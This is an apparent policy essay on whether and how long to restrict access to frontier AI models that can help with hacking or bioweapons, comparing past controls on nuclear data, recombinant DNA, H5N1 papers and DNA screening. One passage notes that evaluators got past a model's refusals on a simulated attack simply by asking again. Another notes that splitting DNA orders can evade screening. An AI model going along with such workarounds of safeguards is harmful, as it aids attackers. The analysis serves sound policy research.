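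The premise that the strongest models add materially to an attacker's abilities now has good support for hacking, but less for biology. Kapoor and colleagues cited two 2024 studies in which language models gave would-be biological attackers no significant advantage over the internet in finding information. Those studies tested far weaker models than today's. The cyber results still can't show that current models would help with a biological attack, because someone who wants to release a biological virus must also make it, and Zero Energy had no laboratory.

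#### Small increases that add up

A rule that judges releases by their marginal risk can allow small steps to add up to a large one, as GPT-2's staged release already illustrated. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends that companies or regulators first decide how much total risk they will tolerate.

The hard part of limiting the total risk from releases is agreeing on the limit. Suppose a regulator will accept up to a 5% yearly chance of a serious attack on a power grid, and the current chance is 2%. Three releases that each add one percentage point would bring the risk to that limit, and the regulator should refuse a fourth unless better defences had since lowered the total.

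### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

A model that helps attackers may help defenders even more. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains when publishing research that could be misused makes people safer. That depends partly on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. It also matters whether defenders already knew about the problem, how many more people will work on it after publication, whether a solution exists, and how hard that solution would be to spread.

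These conditions explain why computer security researchers usually publish the flaws they find, after warning the software's maker. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to millions of computers. Secrecy would offer little protection, because attackers might well find the flaw themselves.

A new pathogen is different in almost every respect. A vaccine may take years or may never arrive, as with HIV, and a health service can't vaccinate everyone overnight. Instructions for making the pathogen could therefore help an attacker at once and a defender much later, if at all. The dispute over publishing experiments on H5N1 bird flu was partly about this imbalance. The imbalance is even greater for nuclear weapons, since the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against them.

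Shevlane and Dafoe also describe a 2003 paper that showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building. The researcher came from computer security, where publishing such findings was normal, but locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. Each side followed the customs of its own trade, but locks are much harder to update than software.

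Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers had been mistaken to borrow the computer security view. Much misuse of AI exploits human habits that programmers can't fix. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and people can't easily stop trusting familiar voices. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. They left out benefits such as economic growth, so their conclusion was not a complete argument for secrecy.

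#### Finding flaws and repairing them

A model that finds software flaws may not fall on the safe side of this comparison, even though software is easy to repair. Publishing a single flaw prompts one repair, but people with access to the model can look for flaws in every program they can examine, and may find more than programmers can manage to repair. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), a think-tank commentary that favours openness, notes that the systems for repairing flaws often can't keep up with existing reports.

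Some software is also nearly as hard to change as a lock. A water company, for example, may have to stop a pump to update it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* points out that industrial control systems can't install repairs within three days, and suggests disconnecting them from the internet where possible. Ampyx sells consulting to companies that run these systems, so it has a commercial interest, but the advice is sensible.

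Defenders also have an advantage because they can inspect their own source code and watch their own networks, which outsiders usually can't do. They lose some of this advantage if safeguards stop them from using the best models. In *The safety penalty*, written for the security vendor Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that restrictive models slow defenders during an attack while attackers use tools without such limits. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for keeping a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely.

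Timing matters at least as much as the total benefit to each side. Suppose a hospital and a criminal get the same model on the same day, and a day later both find the same flaw in the hospital's software. If the hospital needs 30 days to install a repair, the criminal has a month to break in. If the hospital gets the model two months before the criminal, it can finish the repair first. Attackers may therefore gain more in the weeks after a release, even if defenders gain more over several years.

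The premise that attackers gain more than defenders is probably true for pathogens, and in the short run for systems that are slow to repair. It is doubtful for software that its makers can repair quickly. Where the premise is true only in the short run, it supports delaying open access rather than restricting it permanently.

### How long restriction delays attackers

A delay helps only if attackers can't get an equally good model elsewhere. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from beginning to end. Both models appeared in April. A company that holds back a model therefore provides little protection unless its rivals also restrict theirs or have working safeguards.

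Open-weight models set a further limit, because no provider can close an attacker's account. Several groups have measured how far these models trail the best closed ones. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The latest cyber estimate, from October, is six to seven months, which Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached by comparing scores on an index compiled by Epoch AI.

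Measurements of general ability give somewhat shorter lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The newest estimate, from 3 December, is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). For each open model, Raschka looked up how long ago a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score.

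| Source | Ability measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (China) | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General | The best available at each time | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | Open models as a group | About 4.4 months |
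| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (United States) | 177 days |

AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so the two cyber figures don't show that the gap widened between July and October. *How far behind are open models?* also describes a bias in this kind of measurement. The first model to pass a given score has often been a little lucky, and if testers try more closed models than open ones, the luck will usually favour the closed ones and make the lag look too long. Leaving out private models, as Raschka does, can make the lag look too short, since a laboratory may have reached the same score months before it released anything.

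Mantell and Stewart (2026) report the scores behind the October figure in *The Epoch Brief*: 160 for GLM-5.3, 165 for Mythos Preview and 171 for the best closed models. They caution that some scores come from only a few tests. But if these are roughly right, nobody could yet download a model that matched Mythos Preview at hacking six months after Anthropic announced it. Publishing Mythos Preview's weights in April would then have given attackers that ability at least half a year sooner.

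The open version may also be cheaper for attackers when it arrives. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with the closed models in its comparison. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again.

#### What American rules can reach

Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the White House framework of August 2026 states that it should not be read as restricting open models after their release. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3, because it relies on developers cooperating with the US government before release.

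Officials had also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Another option was to put the Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would have cut them off from American suppliers that lacked a licence. According to Lawfare, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions on open models. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban and decided against it. Tech Policy Press published the middle position that a ban would be a terrible idea but developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks.

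In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argued in September that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A government order to a hosted service has an immediate effect, as the June order to Anthropic showed. An order could also stop an American company from publishing a model. After publication, no exporter is left to stop, because people in other countries can copy the file from each other.

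Controls on equipment apply at an earlier stage. Just Security observes that restrictions on advanced chip-making machinery still impose costs and delays, but doubts that export controls will succeed where open releases spread new techniques around the world. That doubt seems right for models already published. For future models, slowing a foreign developer's training could lengthen the lag, though it would also slow harmless work.

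By Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model was about three months behind the best Chinese one, so a ban on American releases alone would have kept little from attackers, who could have downloaded the Chinese model. Such a ban might matter more if an American company planned to publish a model stronger than Kimi K3.1 Pro. A rule covering only models stronger than those already openly available would delay attackers more and leave most American developers alone.

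#### The unilateralist's curse

Restriction can fail even if nearly every developer is careful. Suppose that ten developers each have a model that would be dangerous to publish, and that each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging release safe. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

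If ten developers decide independently whether to release a dangerous system, and each makes the right decision 19 times out of 20, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will release it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any member of a group can act alone and nobody can undo the result.

The 40% figure assumes that developers make errors independently. However, they run similar tests and read the same papers, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If their errors always coincided, the chance of a release would fall to 5%, but all ten would then publish together. Competition could make errors less likely to coincide, because a developer whose rivals hold back may see a market opportunity. If no two developers ever made the error at the same time, the chance of a release would rise to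 50%.

Assuming the same 5% chance of error for every developer also hides the effect of the least careful one. If nine developers had a 1% chance of error and the tenth had a 30% chance, the group's risk would still be about 36%. Making the nine even more careful could lower that only to 30%. This is a problem for voluntary commitments, since a careless developer is probably the least likely to sign one.

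A release can also influence later decisions. Once one developer has published a dangerous model, publishing a similar one adds little risk, so other developers may reasonably conclude that holding back achieves little. But if every developer expects someone else to publish soon, they can all reason this way before anyone has published. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to set this reasoning aside and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

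Giving every developer a veto would create the reverse problem. If each of ten developers had an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, there would be a 40% chance that at least one blocked it. Under a majority vote, six or more would have to be wrong, and the chance of that is about three in a million. The vote would help much less if developers tended to make the same errors, and no one has the authority to hold one among developers in the United States and China.

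### Whether the delay is worth its costs

Restricting access gives a few companies and officials power over everyone else. Kapoor and colleagues object that the developer of a closed model decides alone what the model may do, while people who hold an open model's weights can change its behaviour. The Stimson commentary gives an example from June. When Anthropic released Fable 5, the system switched users to a weaker model, without telling them, if their requests looked like attempts to copy Fable 5. AI researchers protested, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible within two days of the release.

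The government's order to Anthropic the next day showed foreign customers that Washington could cut them off from an American model at will. The Stimson commentary warns that their governments may choose Chinese models instead. That would also weaken the restriction, because the United States has less influence over developers in China. Open weights can reduce foreign customers' dependence but not remove it, because running a large model still takes chips that very few companies make.

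Closed models also make research harder. Scientists can't repeat an experiment on a hosted model after the company retires the model, and safeguards can block legitimate work. Kapoor and colleagues mention a study that simulated people's online behavior, including abusive behavior, which most closed models would have refused to produce.

Mozilla's examples of small organisations that rely on open AI include a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. A service in a distant data centre would be a poor substitute for either. But neither needs a model that can break into a company network, so these examples are good reasons to leave weaker models open but offer little evidence on whether the strongest should be.

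The worry that restriction leaves small organisations undefended is more serious. A dental clinic with no security staff would gain little from downloading a frontier model. If Microsoft has early access and uses it to fix flaws in Windows, the clinic gets the fixes in its next update. The organisations most at risk are those that could use a powerful model for defence but haven't been given access, such as a regional hospital group or the few volunteers who maintain a widely used program. They must wait while attackers look for another way to get the same ability.

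#### Buying time for repair

Supporters of restriction can accept these drawbacks and still argue that a temporary restriction gives time for repair. Even the Stimson Center commentary concedes that restriction may have been the right choice for Mythos Preview, the first model of its kind. AISI likewise describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

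That time is valuable only if defenders use it. The Stimson commentary argues that trying to keep models from bad actors draws money and attention away from better defences, and notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. The proposed cut is a strong reason to doubt that the government will use the time well. It is weaker evidence that restriction caused the neglect, because a government can restrict a model and pay for repairs at the same time, and this administration might have proposed the cut anyway.

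The measured lag also suggests how long a restriction should last. After about half a year, attackers may be able to download a similar system, so keeping the public from a hosted version adds little security while the drawbacks continue. Anthropic waited about two months after Mythos Preview before releasing Fable 5, a public version with safeguards. Publishing the weights is a harder decision because it can't be undone, and a developer unsure whether defenders are ready has good reason to wait longer.

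A series of temporary restrictions can still become permanent in practice. If a stronger model arrives every few months and each begins with a period of restricted access, outsiders will always be one model behind. Developers could reduce this disadvantage by naming in advance the date or the repairs that would end each restriction, and by adding smaller defenders to the group with early access as the worst flaws are fixed.

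## Precedents in nuclear physics and biology

Physicists tried in 1939 to restrict dangerous knowledge for a time and to share it early with a chosen few, and biologists tried something similar in 2011. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) advised AI researchers to learn from fields with longer experience of such problems. Most of the options now under discussion for AI, from voluntary restraint to government ownership, have already been tried in nuclear physics or biology. The comparisons need some care because several of the controls that worked best were on physical things, such as uranium, that can't be copied like a file.

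### The fission papers of 1939 and 1940

When a uranium nucleus splits, it can release neutrons that split other nuclei. In January 1939, nobody had measured how many neutrons each split released, which would determine whether a chain reaction, and perhaps a bomb, was possible.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, wanted to keep Germany from learning whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's history based on the physicists' papers and on interviews, describes how Szilard approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

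In March, teams at Columbia and in Paris each found that fission does release neutrons. The Paris team, under Frédéric Joliot, published this finding, but the number of neutrons per split was still unpublished. On 31 March Szilard and another refugee physicist, Victor Weisskopf, telegraphed a plan to Paris:

- Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, which would record who had discovered what first.
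- The journals would delay printing until it was clear that no harm would follow.
- In the meantime, authors would send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark.

Leading British physicists supported the plan, and several American laboratories promised to cooperate, but Joliot refused. In its first telegram, his team called the plan reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported that a laboratory in Washington had seen neutrons. (Those neutrons came from a harmless side effect.) Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, blames Joliot's refusal on a letter that the Physical Review received before all the Americans had joined.

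Weart's explanation is fuller and more convincing. Joliot's team disliked secrecy on principle and doubted that everyone would comply. They also needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power. As far as they knew, the plan came only from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group.

On 22 April the French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany warned their governments, and both countries began official research. Only the teams in New York and Paris had been doing this experiment, so two groups were enough for the unilateralist's curse to occur.

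#### The second attempt

Secrecy worked better in 1940. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for building a reactor. But George Pegram, who oversaw the Columbia group, asked Fermi to keep the result secret, and he did. German physicists later got carbon's absorption wrong, gave up on it and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. A stronger claim would be hard to support because the German project had other problems, including a lack of money and political support.

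Authors did not always recognise which findings were dangerous. Louis Turner of Princeton wrote a paper predicting the element later named plutonium, and agreed to withhold it at Szilard's request. But on 15 June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the process Turner had described, because they had not connected it with fission.

Their paper brought protests from as far away as Britain and strengthened support for a committee under Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin. Smyth dates Breit's proposal to April 1940, while Weart dates it to around the beginning of June. Journal editors sent Breit their papers on fission. The committee approved the harmless ones for publication and circulated the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so that authors would not lose credit.

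Within weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published about fission, with no government involvement. Szilard had asked a government committee for help that April, and an admiral had suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

The German invasion of France probably did more than the design of the committee to change physicists' minds. Breit also had an advantage nobody has in AI, because nearly all important American physics papers went through a few journals. An AI developer can publish weights on its own website without asking an editor. But Joliot's reasons for refusing would make sense to any AI company that fears its rivals will publish first and needs results to attract money.

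### Information that is secret from the start

After the war, Congress replaced voluntary secrecy with law. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. It excluded only data that the new Atomic Energy Commission decided were safe to publish. Such information is often called "born secret" because it is restricted without any official having to classify it.

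Congress wrote these rules, but scientists had campaigned for civilian control and kept a formal role. The president appointed five commissioners, who could hold no other job, and nine civilians to advise them on technical matters. A military committee could take its objections to the secretaries of war and the navy, who could refer them to the president.

A person normally needed an FBI investigation of their "character, associations, and loyalty" and then the commission's approval to see restricted data. Anyone who passed on such data intending to harm the United States could face life in prison or, if the jury recommended it, death.

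Vetting for loyalty could also punish dissent. In 1954 the commission revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime bomb laboratory and chaired the commission's scientific advisers. It cited his past links with communists, but the charges against him also included his opposition to developing the hydrogen bomb. The US energy secretary voided the decision in 2022 because the process had been unfair.

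#### Owning the material

The Act controlled uranium and plutonium as well as information. The commission owned all the fissionable material in the country. It could distribute small amounts for research and medicine, but never enough for one applicant to build a weapon. It had to recall the material from anyone who broke the safety rules or used it for an undisclosed purpose.

This is much like structured access, except that the commission could also weigh the material that laboratories returned. If a laboratory borrowed 100 grams and returned 90, someone had to explain the missing 10. Model weights can't be checked this way, because copying them leaves the original file unchanged.

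The Act also required the commission to refuse or restrict licences that would help to create a monopoly in the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The clause had limited effect at first because the government kept the production of fissionable material to itself, and companies could not own nuclear reactors until Congress rewrote the law in 1954. A law on AI licensing could include a similar clause to address the fear that licences would protect large companies.

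#### What secrecy achieved

The secrecy imposed by the 1946 Act did not keep the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in 1949, helped by spies who had worked inside the American project. The Act also angered Britain, which had been a partner in that project, by stopping the exchange of information. Britain built its own bomb by 1952. Congress began to loosen the rules in 1951 with *Public Law 235*, which allowed the United States to share some restricted data with other countries.

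In 1979 the US government went to court to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author had used public sources and interviews. A judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information.

Readers of the article still could not build hydrogen bombs, because they had no plutonium or enriched uranium. These scarce materials were a second barrier when secrecy failed. The chips needed to train AI models are a similar barrier, but someone who obtains a finished model's weights needs far fewer chips to run it.

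Lawmakers in 1946 could mostly separate weapons data from the rest of physics, though their secrecy rules also covered civilian nuclear power. A general-purpose model's weights can't be divided that way, so making frontier models "born secret" would restrict their harmless abilities along with the dangerous ones.

### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. This technique, called recombinant DNA, often used *E. coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut. Some researchers worried that a laboratory strain carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people.

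In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in Science asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One added genes for toxins or new antibiotic resistance to bacteria. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause tumours, to DNA that could copy itself. Scientists appear to have observed the moratorium, although nobody had the power to enforce it.

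In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Most were molecular biologists, but a few lawyers and more than a dozen journalists also came. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research, with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment, and not to do a few of the experiments.

The precautions combined physical containment, which kept organisms inside the laboratory, with biological containment, which used bacteria too weak to survive outside it. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into detailed guidelines with four levels of physical containment.

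| Level | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Limited entry and more careful handling |
| P3 | Safety cabinets, and air pressure that draws air into the laboratory |
| P4 | An isolated area with airlocks, sealed cabinets, showers and changes of clothing |

A researcher could do a riskier experiment at a lower level of physical containment by using weaker bacteria. The guidelines bound only researchers with NIH funding, though companies followed them voluntarily. They still exist and call for each research institution to have a biosafety committee (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*).

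NIH began to relax the rules in 1978, as evidence grew that most experiments were less dangerous than people had feared. Bacteria were producing human insulin that same year, and patients could buy it from 1982. No known epidemic has come from this work. As with GPT-2's staged release, this doesn't show whether the precautions prevented harm or were unnecessary, but they were at least designed to be loosened.

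#### Who set the agenda

Senator Edward Kennedy praised the scientists for considering the consequences of their work but called their effort inadequate, because scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. They were judging their own experiments, and they had framed the question narrowly as one of accidental escape, which biologists could answer with better laboratories. The organisers left out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes.

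A narrow agenda helped the scientists agree in four days, and they had made some sacrifice by delaying their own work. But leaving out weapons looks bad in hindsight, because the Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme to use genetic engineering for biological weapons, and better laboratory containment did nothing to stop it.

The public got involved anyway. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and set up a review board of residents who were not specialists. After months of hearings, the board let the work continue with extra safeguards. In 1978 the US health secretary, Joseph Califano, enlarged NIH's advisory committee and added more public members, including people with knowledge of law, ethics and public health.

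The Cambridge board is good evidence that people outside a field can judge a technical risk if they have enough time and can question experts on both sides. An AI panel could copy that part of its design quite easily.

The moratorium would be harder to repeat with AI. In 1974 relatively few laboratories could do these experiments, most of them relied on public grants, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. In March 2023 thousands of people, including prominent AI researchers, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of the most powerful models for six months, but no major developer did.

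Graded containment has had more influence. Anthropic loosely modelled the AI safety levels it introduced in 2023 on the biosafety levels used for dangerous organisms. The idea is sensible, but a model weakened enough to be harmless may no longer do the work people want from it, whereas biologists could make bacteria safer by weakening them in ways that didn't affect the experiment.

### The H5N1 papers

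The dispute over H5N1 bird flu in 2011 and 2012 is the closest thing to a test of selective access to dangerous knowledge. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both funded by the NIH, each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The results could help health officials recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses, but they could also help someone make a pandemic virus.

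Fouchier had submitted his paper to Science, and Kawaoka his to Nature. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts set up in 2004, to review both. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board could only advise, but the journals were willing to follow its recommendation if the government found a way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them.

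That meant answering several questions within weeks:

- Which scientists and health officials needed the details, and who would decide?
- Who would hold the full papers and send them out?
- What would stop a recipient from passing them on?
- Which country's law would apply to all this?

Nobody found workable answers in time. Freedom-of-information law made it hard for the US government to hold unclassified details without releasing them to the public, and export controls complicated sending them to scientists abroad. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal. He had already described some of the work at a conference in Malta.

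Fairness was a problem too. Fouchier had started from a virus found in Indonesia, which had stopped sharing its flu samples a few years earlier because it feared richer countries would get most of the benefits. A system in which Americans and Europeans decided whether Indonesian officials could read the results would have confirmed that fear.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together 22 people, mostly flu experts and including both lead researchers. The group favored publishing the full papers after a delay, partly because no system for sharing the details could be ready soon. In late March the advisory board reviewed revised versions and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The board had heard new information, including that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets infected through the air than many had believed. Both papers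 appeared in full by the end of June.

The reversal does not prove that the board was wrong in December, because the board was later judging different manuscripts with different evidence. It also does not prove that selective access can't work, because officials had to invent the system after the experiments were finished and widely known, which is a very bad time to start. The same month, the US government adopted the policy on dual-use research that required reviewers to look for such dangers earlier, when they could still change the experiment.

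Structured access lets AI developers allow people to use a model without handing over the model itself. The journals had no such option, since Science could only show someone the mutations or withhold them. This advantage is smaller for a model's answers, which can be shared just like the mutations in a paper. A vetted virologist who asks a model which mutations would make a virus spread can forward the answer to anyone.

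### Registered laboratories and the anthrax letters

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a white supremacist, ordered plague bacteria by mail from an American supplier. Prosecutors charged him with fraud because no law prohibited private citizens from owning the bacteria. Congress responded in 1996 with controls on laboratories that sent or received the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents.

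A 2002 US law extended controls on dangerous pathogens and toxins to anyone who merely possessed them. Laboratories that hold them must register with the Department of Health and Human Services or the Department of Agriculture, keep records and accept inspections. Each person with access must also pass an FBI check at least every three years. The FBI mainly searches government databases for reasons to bar someone, such as a serious criminal record.

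Such a check would probably not have stopped the attack that prompted the 2002 law. In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist who had spent years working on anthrax vaccines. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could bring charges. A National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from, so some doubt remains about the FBI's conclusion.

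If the FBI was right about Ivins, the attacker had the credentials that vetters look for. Ivins also helped investigators examine the letters. A panel of mental health experts later concluded that his psychiatric history would have disqualified him from a security clearance if the Army had reviewed it properly.

Since 2012, rules for the most dangerous agents have required more than the database search. Laboratories must assess each person's suitability before giving access and watch for signs of trouble afterwards. This is intrusive and may discourage staff from seeking help for depression, but a one-time check cannot detect a later change in someone's intentions.

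Inventories also work less well for bacteria than for uranium. An insider can take a trace of a culture and grow more, so the inventory may not show a loss. A provider that hosts an AI model can detect misuse somewhat more easily because it can record every request, but it still has to find the harmful one among millions.

### Screening orders for DNA

Controls on live pathogens are less useful if someone can build a pathogen from its genetic sequence. In 2002 scientists in New York State did this with poliovirus, using synthetic DNA. Many laboratories order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, which can check each sequence and customer before shipping.

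DNA suppliers started screening orders before the government asked them to. Epstein and colleagues describe how one company, Blue Heron, tested screening software after the 2001 attacks. Many suppliers still didn't screen every order in 2006, when a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to buy a small fragment of smallpox DNA. Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium that year to share safety practices and lobby for rules they considered sensible.

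DNA suppliers had some reason to worry about official rules. A 2004 US law on smallpox covered any virus with at least 85% of the smallpox virus's gene sequence, which arguably included the virus used in the vaccine. A supplier could have feared a long prison sentence for filling a harmless order.

But competition could also lower the companies' own standards. In 2009 two large suppliers proposed an automated check against a fixed list, which was faster and cheaper than having people review doubtful matches. Critics called it less effective than the screening many companies already did, and the two suppliers withdrew it within a few months. They and three others then agreed on a common screening protocol.

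The federal government issued voluntary guidance on screening synthetic DNA in 2010 and revised it in 2023. ASPR's *synthetic nucleic acid screening* summarises the revision, which recommends that customers check anyone they pass dangerous sequences to, and that makers of DNA-printing machines check their buyers.

#### The 2026 policy

In 2006, the biosecurity advisory board recommended tying federal research money to screening. A 2024 framework tried to do this but relied mainly on suppliers to declare that they complied. President Trump ordered a revision in May 2025, and the White House issued a replacement on 5 November 2026. Its main rules will be fully in force in October 2027. The table draws on NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

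| Who | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| Researchers with federal life-sciences funding | Buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that print them only from approved suppliers |
| Suppliers | Screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years |
| Makers of DNA-printing machines | Build new machines to refuse any job that an approved screening service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
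| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Write the standards, verify screening services and try to get dangerous orders past them |
| Health department, with the Department of Agriculture | Publish the list of approved suppliers |

A violation can cost a researcher federal funding for up to five years and can count against the whole institution.

The policy's largest gap is that it covers only recipients of federal funding. An estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens receives no such funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Wang (2026) reports other objections in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese newspaper article on the policy. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that someone could split an order into short pieces from different suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that machines already in laboratories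 are exempt, and Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get enough money for its new work.

An attacker can split a DNA order among several suppliers, much as they can split a question among several AI models. In 2004 the geneticist George Church proposed a clearinghouse that could look for related orders across suppliers. AI companies could compare suspicious accounts in the same way, but they would have to share some customer information with rivals.

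Screening coverage is much lower abroad. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Some others may screen without saying so. Britain has voluntary guidance, and the European Union is considering a law with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue.

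American rules can still influence foreign suppliers that want American customers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) estimates that American buyers account for 30% to 40% of purchases and that rules for the whole US market might reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would have the Commerce Department write such rules.

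Major American suppliers support legislation that covers everyone. This is some of the better evidence for joint rule-making, since companies developed much of the method and then asked the government to enforce it. They also have a commercial reason to support it, because a company that pays for screening loses business to one that doesn't. Mehta and Hopkins warn that the rules could favour large suppliers, which can more easily afford to comply. The process was also slow, taking nearly 20 years to get from the advisory board's recommendation to a funding rule backed by independent verification.

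### What carries over to AI

The usefulness of each control depends partly on how easily someone can copy the thing it protects.

| Controlled item | Can a holder copy it? | Can the owner notice a theft? |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium or plutonium | No | Usually, by weighing what is left |
| A live pathogen | Yes, with skill and equipment | Often not, because a trace is enough |
| An unpublished scientific result | Yes, by repeating it to someone | Rarely |
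| Model weights | Yes, cheaply and exactly | Only if security systems detect the copying |

Model weights are more like an unpublished result than like uranium because they can be copied, so a law that relied on counting them would fail. Controls on the chips needed for training are more likely to work, but they apply before anyone knows exactly what a model can do.

DNA screening can protect against biological misuse of AI even after a model's weights are published. A model can design a dangerous sequence, but a person still has to turn it into DNA, and a supplier may refuse the order. Screening will need to improve to remain effective. Mehta and Hopkins expect AI to make it easier to design sequences that a fixed list of known dangers would miss.

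Hacking has no equivalent step, because writing a program that breaks into a server requires no supplier or laboratory. This strengthens the case for controlling access to models that are good at hacking, although patching software is easier than vaccinating a population. A single access rule for hacking and biological threats would probably be too strict for one or too loose for the other.

American biology rules also rely heavily on the threat of withdrawing research grants. That worked reasonably well at universities, but it would have little effect on Anthropic or OpenAI, because private investors and customers pay for most frontier AI. Government contracts give officials some leverage, but a company can avoid it by declining the contracts. Covering every developer would require a law that applies regardless of funding.

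The practical advice from H5N1 applies to AI almost unchanged. Before they have a dangerous result to protect, officials and developers should agree on who may receive it, who decides, and what happens if it leaks. Developers that give selected organisations early access to a model have settled part of this for their own customers. The problem is harder when a model produces a dangerous discovery that people in another country need to defend themselves. No company or government yet has an agreed way to send it to them.

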